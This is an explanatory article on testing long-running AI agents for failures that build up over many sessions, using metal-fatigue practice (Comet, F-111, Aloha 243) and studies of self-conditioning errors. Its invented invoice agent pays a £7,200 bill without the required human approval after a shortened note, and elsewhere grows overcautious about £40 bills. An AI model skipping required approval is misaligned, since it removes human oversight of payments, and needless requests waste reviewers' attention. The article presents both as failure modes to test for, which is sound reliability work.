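# Testing long-running AI agents for failures that build up over many cycles

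## Long-running agents and what short tests leave open

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. Early agents mostly worked on one job for minutes and carried nothing into the next. Many now work for days or weeks, some with no planned end, and they carry notes and unfinished work from one stretch of work into the next. Developers still test most agents briefly and from a clean start. These tests don't show whether an agent that behaves well on its first day still does so after several hundred stretches of work or, if it does not, whether the notes and unfinished work it carried over caused the decline. Aircraft engineers face a similar question about metal, which can crack under a load it has already carried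 many thousands of times, and their methods offer a model for testing agents.

### What an agent carries with it

An agent is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the loop, the tools, the memory and the standing instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

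The model can see only a limited amount of text at once. This context window holds the instructions, the messages so far and the results of earlier actions. When a job outgrows the window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. The model then works from the summary and no longer sees whatever was left out. Information can also be kept in a memory store, which consists of notes, files or records that remain after the window has closed.

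A session is one stretch of work that begins with a fresh context window. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls this a run and uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls. The same guide describes an always-on agent as asleep most of the time. When an event arrives, such as an email or a timer going off, the agent wakes, does the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely.

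A system with frozen weights can still change at the saving step, because its output also depends on the text in its context window. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the AgingBench benchmark, describes how a deployed agent's effective state keeps shifting as it compresses its history, draws on a growing memory store and revises old facts. Each session starts with notes shaped by the previous notes and whatever happened in between. If an error gets into the notes, the agent reads it in the next session and may write it back in more certain terms.

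### An invoice agent

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent works 50 sessions a week, and in each one it opens new bills, checks them against orders and pays them. Between sessions it keeps a file of notes, such as which supplier changed its bank details or which department disputes a charge. Its most important rule is that it must ask a person before paying any bill above £5,000. The harness loads that rule, word for word, at the start of every session.

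The rule itself therefore cannot fade, but the agent's notes can still lead it to break the rule. Suppose that in week 3 the finance manager approves a £6,100 bill from a supplier called Hartley and adds that the next one, for the same job, is fine too. The agent notes that the manager has approved Hartley's next bill. In week 7 it shortens its long notes, and the entry becomes "Hartley: approved by manager". In week 12 a Hartley bill for £7,200 arrives for a different job. The agent reads the rule and the note, concludes that a person has already approved the bill, and pays it. The model and the instructions have not changed since the first day, and a fresh copy of the agent would have asked for approval.

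A payment tool that blocks large sums would prevent this, and a company that can build one should. The example relies on the agent to follow the rule because many real instructions, such as "check with legal if the wording is unusual", can't be reduced to a number that software can enforce.

### How long agents run now

"Long-running" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different. The most literal meaning is work without a break. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's engineers asked their model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, helper agents that work under its direction, for eight days without a pause, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports a 30-hour job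 in which the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. Developers choose such cases for a launch, so they show what is possible but reveal little about ordinary daily work.

In ordinary use, agents can run for much less time. An earlier Anthropic study of its coding tool Claude Code, quoted in the newsletter Latent Space, found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The same passage explains a often misunderstood figure from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The figure, about five hours at the time, is how long the task would take a human. It measures the task's difficulty, and the model's own running time may be far shorter.

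An agent can also run for a long time while doing little in any one hour. The stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) spends most of its time waiting. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The invoice agent is of this kind, and so are many of the products now reaching the public. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes them as agents that "retain context and keep working over time". A month earlier OpenAI was testing a mode for its coding agent Codex in which the agent sets itself follow-up tasks across sessions and works until someone puts it to sleep, according to a Wired report relayed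 by Slashdot (*OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent*, 2026). Falling costs are part of the reason for this trend. Anthropic found that solving a task on one long coding benchmark was 78% cheaper with its model Opus 5.5 than with the earlier Opus 5, while the saving on typical work was 40%.

Headlong, an open-source harness, is at the far end of the range because its agent runs without pause. According to Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a person's message enters a stream of thought already in progress instead of starting a session.

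When testing for build-up, it is better to measure a run in cycles than in clock time. A cycle is whatever unit repeats, such as a step, a summary or a session. An agent that rewrites its summary every ten minutes has many chances to spoil its notes in a morning, while one that waits three weeks for a delivery and writes nothing down has none. The natural cycle for the invoice agent is the session. Headlong has no sessions, so its cycle might be each compaction or each thousand steps.

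Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction among three properties that people often confuse. A long-horizon task needs many steps in sequence. A long-context model can take in a lot of text at once. A system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available at a later one. Each property can occur without the others. The invoice agent's sessions are short and its context window need not be large, but its long-term memory is enough for earlier sessions to affect later ones.

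### What the usual evaluation measures

In a typical agent evaluation, the tester sets up a clean copy of an environment, such as a code repository with a known bug, and starts the agent with an empty memory. The agent works until it stops or runs out of time. A program then checks the final state, for example by running the repository's tests, and records a pass or a fail. The tester deletes everything and moves to the next task. The score is the average over all tasks.

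The reset makes the attempts comparable and keeps a failure in task 12 from affecting task 13. But it also removes whatever could build up from one task to the next. A thousand such attempts give a good estimate of how the agent performs on its first day, but no estimate of how it performs on day 200. Zhu and colleagues complain that developers still mostly evaluate long-lived agents "like freshly initialized models".

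Making the single task longer helps only in part. An eight-day run gives damage time to accumulate through compaction and half-finished work, but the agent still starts with no history, and its state is deleted at the end. A single pass or fail also becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, a pattern Chen and colleagues see across the literature they survey. If the invoice agent pays 400 bills correctly and one wrongly, a "fail" for the month is accurate but almost useless. The tester would want to know which bill it was, what the notes contained at that point, and whether the same agent would have paid it correctly in week 1.

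### Inconsistency that needs no build-up

If the invoice agent makes an error in session 340 of a long test, the previous 339 sessions did not necessarily cause it, as recent work on simple questions shows.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across the repeats and the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they did not lack the ability. The gap between this lenient score and the strict one ranged from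 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

Errors could not build up across tries in this experiment because Kelly and colleagues deliberately used single-turn tasks with no tools or harness. The models kept no notes that could become corrupted and no summaries that could omit information. Repetition alone is enough to produce this kind of gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and each try is independent, it will get four tries in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97).

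The percentages do not carry over to office work. The researchers included a seed question only if at least one model in a panel of five had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam has many questions that models tend to get wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. In office work, too, though, a model can fail on its hundredth attempt at a task for the same reason it might have failed on its first.

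### Three explanations for a late failure

The same arithmetic applies to the invoice agent. Say that in any session it has a 1 in 500 chance of paying a bill above £5,000 without asking, and that this chance never changes. The probability of at least one such payment in *n* sessions is then

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

which comes to about 10% for one week of 50 sessions and about 93% for half a year. The agent is no worse in June than it was in January. It has simply had 1,300 chances. The timing can mislead as well: more than a third of such agents would get through ten clean weeks before their first slip, and to their owners it would look as if a good agent had gone bad. Many of the mishaps on Prakash's list, such as a process that restarts or a message that arrives twice, can strike like this in any week.

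A second possibility is that the work got harder. Towards the end of the financial year, the bills may be larger, more of them may come from new suppliers, and some suppliers may split one charge into several. In Prakash's example, the supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order. If so, the failure rate does rise from month to month, but a new agent given the same bills would fail just as often.

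Cumulative degradation is a rise in the chance of failure caused by what earlier cycles left behind, such as the Hartley note. To distinguish it from a rise caused by harder work, the tester needs to know how a copy of the agent with its original notes would have handled the same bills, and the company's own records do not contain that information. The invented figures below illustrate such a comparison, using the chance of an unapproved payment per session.

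| Explanation | Agent in week 1 | Same agent in week 20 | Copy with week 1 notes, given week 20's bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many chances at a constant rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Harder work | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Cumulative degradation | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

Harder work cannot be distinguished from cumulative degradation using only the first two columns, which are all that most companies will have. More than one explanation can also apply in a real case, as when harder bills lead to more exceptions and more exceptions lead to messier notes. Even a fivefold rise is easy to miss by watching, because at 1 in 100 an agent still makes no unapproved payments in about three out of every five weeks. Distinguishing the explanations in practice takes repeated runs and an estimate of the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next cycle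 given no failure so far.

For the invoice agent, the failure to count is a payment above £5,000 that no person has approved. The agent has degraded if this failure is more likely with its accumulated notes than with its starting notes, given the same bills, model, harness and instructions. One bad payment or one bad month is not enough to show this. A new model from the supplier may also change the failure rate, but that change comes from outside the agent's own history.

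The comparison has to account for how notes help the agent. By week 20 the agent knows which suppliers send duplicates, and a copy without that knowledge may handle duplicates worse, so an agent can improve at one part of its job while it gets worse at another. It can also become too cautious and start asking the manager about £40 bills. This is a fault, and a serious one if people begin to approve its requests without reading them. Testers should count these unnecessary requests separately from unapproved payments, because in a combined total a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

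In the Hartley case, strong evidence would come from two tests. In the first, the tester gives the £7,200 bill many times to the agent with its week 12 notes and many times to a copy with its week 1 notes, and the agent usually pays while the copy usually asks. In the second, the tester deletes only the line about Hartley from the week 12 notes, and the agent goes back to asking.

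## How engineers test and manage metal fatigue

In the Hartley example, the shortened note did no harm for five weeks, then led to a bad payment. Metal fatigue can also go unnoticed until a part breaks. Engineers have studied the problem since railway axles began to snap in the nineteenth century. Aircraft regulators have used the results to set rules on how long to test a structure, when to inspect it and when to stop using it.

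### How small loads break a strong part

The strength of a part is the load that breaks it in a single pull. Fatigue can break the same part at a much lower load because stress, the force per unit area, is higher in some places, such as the corner of a window, the edge of a rivet hole or the bottom of a scratch. Each load makes layers of atoms there slip slightly past one another, and they don't slip all the way back when the load is removed. After many repetitions, a tiny crack opens. Each further load lengthens the crack slightly, and the stress at its tip rises as it grows. Eventually the remaining metal can't carry an ordinary load, and the part suddenly breaks. *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to 90% of structural failures to fatigue.

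### Counting cycles to failure

For metal, a cycle is one application and removal of a load, such as one pressurisation of an aircraft cabin. To find out how many cycles a metal survives, engineers load identical specimens repeatedly at a fixed level until they break, then repeat the test at other levels. A stress-life curve plots the load against the number of cycles to failure. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (Cartiaux, Ehrlacher and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the curve with a simulation of 50 specimens at each of five load levels, in which doubling the load cuts the number of cycles to failure to an eighth.

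Most real parts carry a mixture of loads. Miner's rule, which Arvid Palmgren proposed in 1924 and Milton Miner popularised in 1945, deals with the mixture by adding up fractions of a life. If a part has been through nᵢ cycles at load level i, and the stress-life curve gives Nᵢ cycles to failure at that level, the damage is

D = Σ nᵢ / Nᵢ

and the part should fail when D reaches 1. Suppose a part would last 100,000 cycles at a high load and 1,000,000 at a low one, and that it has so far carried 20,000 high cycles and 300,000 low ones. Then D = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The part has used half its life and should survive another 50,000 high cycles or another 500,000 low ones. Engineers still rely on this sum. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025), for instance, combines it with neural networks to estimate how many flights a part will last.

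Parts do not all fail at exactly D = 1. Specimens that seem identical break after very different numbers of cycles because each has its own microscopic flaws. Engineers therefore draw separate curves for different shares of broken specimens. If D is calculated from the curve at which half have failed, a part at D = 1 has a 50% chance of having already broken. Cartiaux and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of failure at other values of D. With the spread of lives in their simulation, a part at D = 0.5 on that curve, or half its predicted life, still has a 22% chance of having broken. On the more cautious curve at which 5% have failed, the same value of D means a chance of about 2%.

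The sum also leaves out the order of the loads, which affects fatigue damage in real metal. A heavy early load can leave the metal around a crack tip compressed, so that later loads open the crack less and it grows more slowly, but in Miner's rule an overload can only add to D. Light cycles followed by heavy ones can do more damage than the sum predicts.

### The Comet and safe life

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its designers followed the safe-life philosophy, in which engineers use tests and analysis to set the number of cycles a structure should survive without significant cracking, and repair or replace it once it reaches that number. The Comet's target was 10,000 flights.

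On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, de Havilland then modified the fleet against every cause it could imagine but did not consider cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 flights, and 21 people died.

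Investigators put a third Comet in a water tank and pumped water into and out of the cabin to imitate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart. The cabin failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window after about 3,060 cycles, 1,230 of them real flights. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) adds that the cabin failed during a check at 33% above normal pressure.

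De Havilland had already run a fatigue test in which its prototype cabin lasted 16,000 cycles. But the company had earlier used the same cabin for strength tests at up to twice the normal pressure. Those overloads had permanently deformed the metal at the window corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been overloaded this way, so the test overestimated their fatigue life several times over.

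A safety margin would not have made up for testing the Comet's fatigue life on a prototype cabin that had already been through strength tests. Under the FAA's much later guidance for manufacturers, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), engineers calculate a safe life by dividing the cycles survived in a test by a scatter factor of at least 3. A factor of 3 would have given the Comet a safe life of about 5,300 flights, more than any of the three broken aircraft reached. The scatter factor covers ordinary variation among similar parts, but the strength tests had made the prototype different from the cabins in service. British rules later required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been through strength tests. A tester could repeat the mistake with an AI agent by starting a long test with a copy that had just been through a round of simulated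 attacks, because its notes might contain warnings that no customer's copy would have.

### How a crack grows

A stress-life curve gives the cycle at which a part breaks but not its condition before then. To plan inspections, engineers also need to know how fast a crack grows. The Paris law, which Paul Paris proposed in 1961, gives the growth in each cycle:

da/dN = C (ΔK)ᵐ

Here a is the crack length and N is the number of cycles. ΔK measures how much the stress around the crack tip varies in one cycle, and for a simple crack it is proportional to the load range times the square root of a. Engineers fit the constants C and m to tests of a particular metal. Boyce and colleagues describe these constants as averages over many small-scale processes, so the constants may be misleading when conditions change the mix of processes.

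Take m = 4 and a constant load range. The fourth power of √a is a², so the growth per cycle is ka² for some constant k. Adding up the cycles between a starting length and an end length gives

N = (1/k) × (1/a(start) − 1/a(end))

Suppose the crack starts at 1 mm, the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm, and k is 1/100,000 with lengths in millimetres.

| Crack length | Cycles so far | Cycles left | Share of life left |
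| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mm | 0 | 95,000 | 100% |
| 2 mm | 50,000 | 45,000 | 47% |
| 5 mm | 80,000 | 15,000 | 16% |
| 10 mm | 90,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 20 mm | 95,000 | 0 | 0% |

More than half the life passes while the crack grows by its first millimetre. The last ten millimetres take 5,000 cycles.

The detection window is the number of cycles between when damage becomes detectable and when it becomes critical. In this example, an inspection method that can find a 2 mm crack gives a window of 45,000 cycles, while one that can only find cracks of at least 5 mm gives 15,000. At least one inspection has to fall inside the window, and engineers usually want more than one because any inspection can miss a crack.

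The length of the window depends heavily on how sharply growth accelerates. With m = 2, the same crack would grow by a roughly constant percentage in each cycle and have 77% of its life left at 2 mm and 46% at 5 mm. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) works through this kind of exponential growth with test data. Using the idea for agents would first require measuring how their errors grow.

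### Fail-safe design

The Comet accidents pushed airliner manufacturers towards fail-safe design. A fail-safe structure has more than one path for the load, so if one member breaks, its neighbours can carry the load until someone finds the break. Designers may also add metal strips that stop or divert a crack. Boeing used this approach in the 707.

On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air 707 freighter lost its right tailplane shortly before it was due to land at Lusaka. The designers had built the tailplane's rear spar from separate elements so that one could fail without disaster. But the recommended inspection took less than half an hour, from which Wanhill and colleagues infer that inspectors only looked at the tailplane. They could not have seen a partial break in the upper part of the spar by doing so. They could have seen a complete break, but the rest of the spar could not carry the load long enough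 for the inspections in use to catch it. In a review of US Air Force failures, Lincoln concludes from a 1973 F-4 accident that a structure is fail-safe only if inspections find the broken member before the second load path fails too.

A company could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose the accounts department reviews the invoice agent's payments every month, as a backup to the agent's rule about asking first. If the reviewers stop reading closely, the company will be relying on that rule alone without realizing it.

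### The F-111 and the flaw present from the first day

On 22 December 1969, a US Air Force F-111 lost its left wing on a low-level training flight, and both pilots died. The aircraft had flown only 107 hours and was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half its design limit. A steel fitting at the wing pivot contained a flaw of 23.4 by 5.9 mm, which had formed during manufacture, and fatigue had lengthened it only a little before the steel snapped. Factory inspectors had missed the flaw because it lay close to a reinforcing rib, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, a chapter of an online handbook for designers.

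The Air Force had relied on the safe-life approach, backed by fatigue tests lasting several service lives. But testing a sound airframe, no matter for how long, cannot show how long a flawed one will last. The Air Force chilled each F-111 already built to about −40 °C, at which steel breaks more easily, and put it under load. If the aircraft survived, any flaw still in it had to be below a certain size.

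For later designs the Air Force adopted damage tolerance, and in 1974 it issued detailed requirements. Designers had to assume that a new structure already contained a flaw, possibly too small to detect. They had to work out how it would grow and show that the structure could carry its loads until an inspection found the flaw. The flaw must not cause failure within two inspection periods in a part that inspectors could reach, or within two service lives in a part they could not. Civil regulators do not accept the two-lifetime rule for parts that cannot be inspected and treat those parts as safe-life.

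The specification also set the size of the flaw that designers had to assume. For one class of structure, this was a surface flaw of 3.18 mm after a high-standard inspection at the factory and 6.35 mm after a special inspection in service. A clean inspection therefore reset the assumed damage to the largest flaw that inspectors might have missed, not to zero. The in-service figure was presumably larger because flaws are harder to find on an assembled aircraft.

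This assumption is pessimistic for many aircraft. Wanhill and colleagues report that in the joints of airliner cabins, as much as 75% of the life can pass before cracks begin to grow steadily. In high-performance aircraft, cracks can start growing almost immediately from flaws smaller than 0.1 mm. Engineers make the assumption for every aircraft because they cannot tell in advance which one has the flaw.

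For the invoice agent, the tester would assume that its notes contain a wrong entry on the first day. The tester would then ask how many sessions pass before the entry causes a bad payment, and whether any planned check would find it first.

### Aloha 243 and many small cracks

On 28 April 1988, about 5.5 metres of cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, as it levelled off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight people were seriously injured, but the crew landed the aircraft. It had made 89,680 flights, though not all of them at full cabin pressure.

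The long joints in the skin of this early 737 relied on glue to carry load between panels. Where the glue failed, the rivets took the load, and cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, another of its case histories, calls this damage insidious because small, hard-to-find cracks can suddenly link up into a long one. Calculating the growth of any single crack would have greatly overestimated the time available to find the damage.

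Boeing's designers had expected internal straps to stop a long crack and let the skin flap open, releasing the pressure gently. Since such damage would be obvious, they saw no need for special inspections for skin cracks. Tests and fleet experience had seemed to support them. But on this aircraft, the glue holding the straps had also failed.

Aloha also measured its maintenance intervals in the wrong unit. It counted flight hours, but cabin cracks grow mainly with the number of flights, because each flight pressurises the cabin. Aloha carried out a heavy check every 15,000 flight hours, when Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But its island flights averaged about 24 minutes, so its aircraft made about as many flights in 15,000 hours as Boeing had expected in 30,000. Measured in flights, Aloha was checking its aircraft less often than Boeing advised.

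*Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It also criticises the FAA, which had required inspections of only some of the joints Boeing had listed, and not of the one that failed. Maintenance staff had come to accept visible corrosion as normal. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

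### Full-scale tests and the limit of validity

Engineers call the condition behind the Aloha accident widespread fatigue damage. The structure has cracks in many places at once, and they are large and close enough together that it no longer has its required strength. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) introduced a requirement for full-scale test evidence that such damage would not occur within an aircraft's design life.

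For a full-scale fatigue test, engineers mount an airframe built like the production aircraft, or a large part of one, in a rig and apply the loads of many successive flights. They typically prepare a sequence that represents a tenth of a service life and repeat it until they reach the planned total. They may leave out loads too small to do damage, but they need to justify any difference between the test and real use. The B-47 bomber showed why such differences matter. Boeing designed it for high altitude, but in 1957 the Air Force began flying it extensively at low altitude, where it met rougher air and made steeper manoeuvres, and several broke up in early 1958.

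When the cycling ends, engineers can judge the structure's condition in two ways. They can apply the highest loads it must withstand. If it holds, it passes, but they don't learn how close it was to failing. They can also do a teardown inspection, in which they take the structure apart and search the pieces for cracks using magnifying glasses, dyes and electrical probes. They can then calculate how much longer the structure would have lasted from the sizes of the cracks.

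Since January 2011, US rules under the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* have also required a limit of validity. This is the number of flights, flight hours or both up to which a manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely. The requirement covers new designs and large airliners already in service. An airline must stop flying an aircraft that reaches the limit unless the FAA has approved an extension, which normally requires more full-scale testing. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains that good maintenance could in theory keep an aircraft flying indefinitely. But the list of necessary tasks grows as the aircraft ages, and engineers can only list the tasks that tests and service have revealed so far.

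The test should simulate at least twice as many flights as the limit set for the aircraft. If an airframe survives 120,000 simulated flights without widespread damage, the limit can be up to 60,000, although the manufacturer may then have to require inspections from 40,000 flights onwards, or replace the vulnerable parts at 40,000 if inspections can't find the cracks. A limit of 40,000 flights, a third of the test, would avoid both. New aircraft can enter service before the test is finished, but until then none may make more than half as many flights as the rig has simulated, so if the rig has reached 30,000, every aircraft must stop at 15,000.

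Wanhill and colleagues point out that the limit in effect restores a safe life to damage-tolerant aircraft. Inspections deal with the cracks that engineers can predict and find, and the limit applies once they can no longer be confident of doing so.

### Carrying the methods over to agents

Some researchers already describe AI systems in related terms. Zhu and colleagues propose "agent lifespan engineering", meaning the measurement, diagnosis and repair of degradation in agents after deployment. They argue that developers of long-lived agents lack the kind of established tools that database and software engineers have. *A Long-Run Persistence Theory for AI Systems* (2026) is closer in form to Miner's rule, because it adds up an "age" score over all cycles, and the total can grow without limit even when the score for each cycle stays within bounds. But it adds scores of the system's condition,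 whereas Miner's rule adds fractions of a life that engineers have measured by breaking specimens. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "fatigue" for decline within a single answer, as the model attends less to the prompt and its internal state drifts. Its tests stop at 120 tokens, or word pieces, so they do not cover anything carried from one session to the next.

The pairings in the table below borrow more directly from aircraft practice. They are a proposal and not an established method.

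| Metal fatigue | Agent counterpart | Example: the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load cycle | Cycle, such as a step, a summary or a session | One session of paying bills |
| Size of the load | Difficulty of the work in a cycle | A routine bill, or a disputed one from a new supplier |
| Crack or flaw | Error in the agent's context, memory or files | "Hartley: approved by manager" |
| Crack length | Range of decisions that the error affects | One supplier's bills, or everyone's |
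| Stress-life curve | Number of cycles to failure at each level of difficulty | Sessions before an unapproved payment |
| Assumed initial flaw | Planted fault, an error that testers insert on purpose | A false approval in the week 1 notes |
| Inspection | Review of the notes, or a probe: a fixed test task repeated during the agent's life | The same £7,200 test bill every month |
| Detection window | Cycles between an error becoming detectable and causing a serious failure | Week 7 to week 12, about 250 sessions |
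| Second load path | Safeguard that works independently of the agent | A payment tool that blocks large sums |
| Full-scale fatigue test | Long run of the complete agent, with its harness and memory | Six months of realistic bills, or 1,300 sessions |
| Teardown inspection | Line-by-line examination of what the agent has stored by the end of the run | Checking every note against the original emails |
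| Limit of validity | Life limit, the number of cycles up to which test evidence supports continued use | 650 sessions, half the length of the test |

The transfer needs four assumptions, and each is open to doubt.

The comparison between agents and fatigued metal holds only if damage lasts. Steel and aluminium cannot repair themselves, but Boyce and colleagues discuss an experiment in which fatigue cracks in very fine-grained platinum stopped and partly healed before growing again along new paths. An agent may also lose some of its damage, either by correcting a note when it meets contrary evidence or by dropping a wrong entry when it shortens its files. If this happens often, the number of cycles an agent has run will be a poor guide to how much damage it has.

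Metal damage also has to grow before it breaks something. The Hartley note is a poor match because it was already as misleading in week 7 as it would ever be. It did nothing until a bill for a different job arrived in week 12, so the time the company had to find it depended on when that bill came rather than on any growth in the error. Other errors might grow, for instance if the agent copied a mistaken approval from one supplier's entry into several more.

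To use Miner's rule, a tester would need damage to add up so that 200 easy sessions and 20 hard ones together use the same share of an agent's life, whatever order they come in. Cartiaux and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that all the randomness lies in the specimen's initial state, so the damage from each cycle depends only on the load and the specimen's current condition. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies with identical notes can behave differently in the next session. A single damage total may also be too simple, since Zhu and colleagues found more than one kind of ageing across the six models and ten memory systems they tested.

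Test specimens have to be independent. Copies of one agent can share a model and a harness, much as metal specimens share an alloy, but they are no longer independent if they also share a memory store or if the tester gives them all the same bills in the same order. One odd bill could then upset every run, and the tester might learn little more from fifty runs than from one about how the agent would handle different bills.

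## How behaviour can degrade within one long run

An agent can degrade before it saves any notes. Suppose the invoice agent works through 400 month-end bills in a single session. It keeps a running total of its payments, its harness compacts the context every hour, and the finance manager sends new instructions while it works. By mid-afternoon, most of the model's context is its own earlier output or a summary of it. This text may contain errors that the model repeats, or lack a rule that it needs. It may also show hours of work towards the wrong goal, or give a supplier's old bank account alongside the new one. Here a cycle is a step or a compaction, because the whole run is one session.

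### Errors that lead to more errors

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so earlier mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it on a simple task with few other sources of error. The models were given a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take until turn 69 to reach that point.

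Sinha and colleagues marked each turn on whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not lower the later scores. Accuracy per turn still fell. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, they kept the length of the history fixed, wrote the model's past answers themselves with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were less affected by length than smaller ones, but no less affected by errors.

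The same researchers read through failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept building on their own mistakes. They found this in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step of a realistic task was wrong.

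An error can also persist without making new ones more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and asked it to number each record and copy or add up some details. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Then, at about step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still wrong 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

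One mistake can produce a hundred wrong lines in a case like this, so counting the lines would be misleading. To estimate a hazard rate, a tester should count the first error in each run, as Serval did.

### How far reasoning protects a model

Both experiments so far used models that answered immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

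The protection is weaker when a model has to look at its earlier attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
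| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that resisted its own errors in the running-total task. The results probably differ because each turn of that task brought a new word, so the model could ignore its old answers, whereas here the wrong solution was an attempt at the same problem. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were still structured like the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually fell. Taking a majority vote over fresh attempts improved accuracy.

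The researchers chose problems that strong open models sometimes got wrong, so the drops would be smaller on easy work. But the pattern also appears outside mathematics. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by about 40% on coding and spatial puzzles when wrong answers were placed in the conversation. In small open models, accuracy fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. This is closer to fatigue than the effect of a single planted error is, because the harm grew with repetition.

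Reasoning may also weaken during a long run. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context makes models reason more briefly and check themselves less often. Prompting them to recheck everything improved their answers, but less so while the extra context remained. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on a test of pattern matching.

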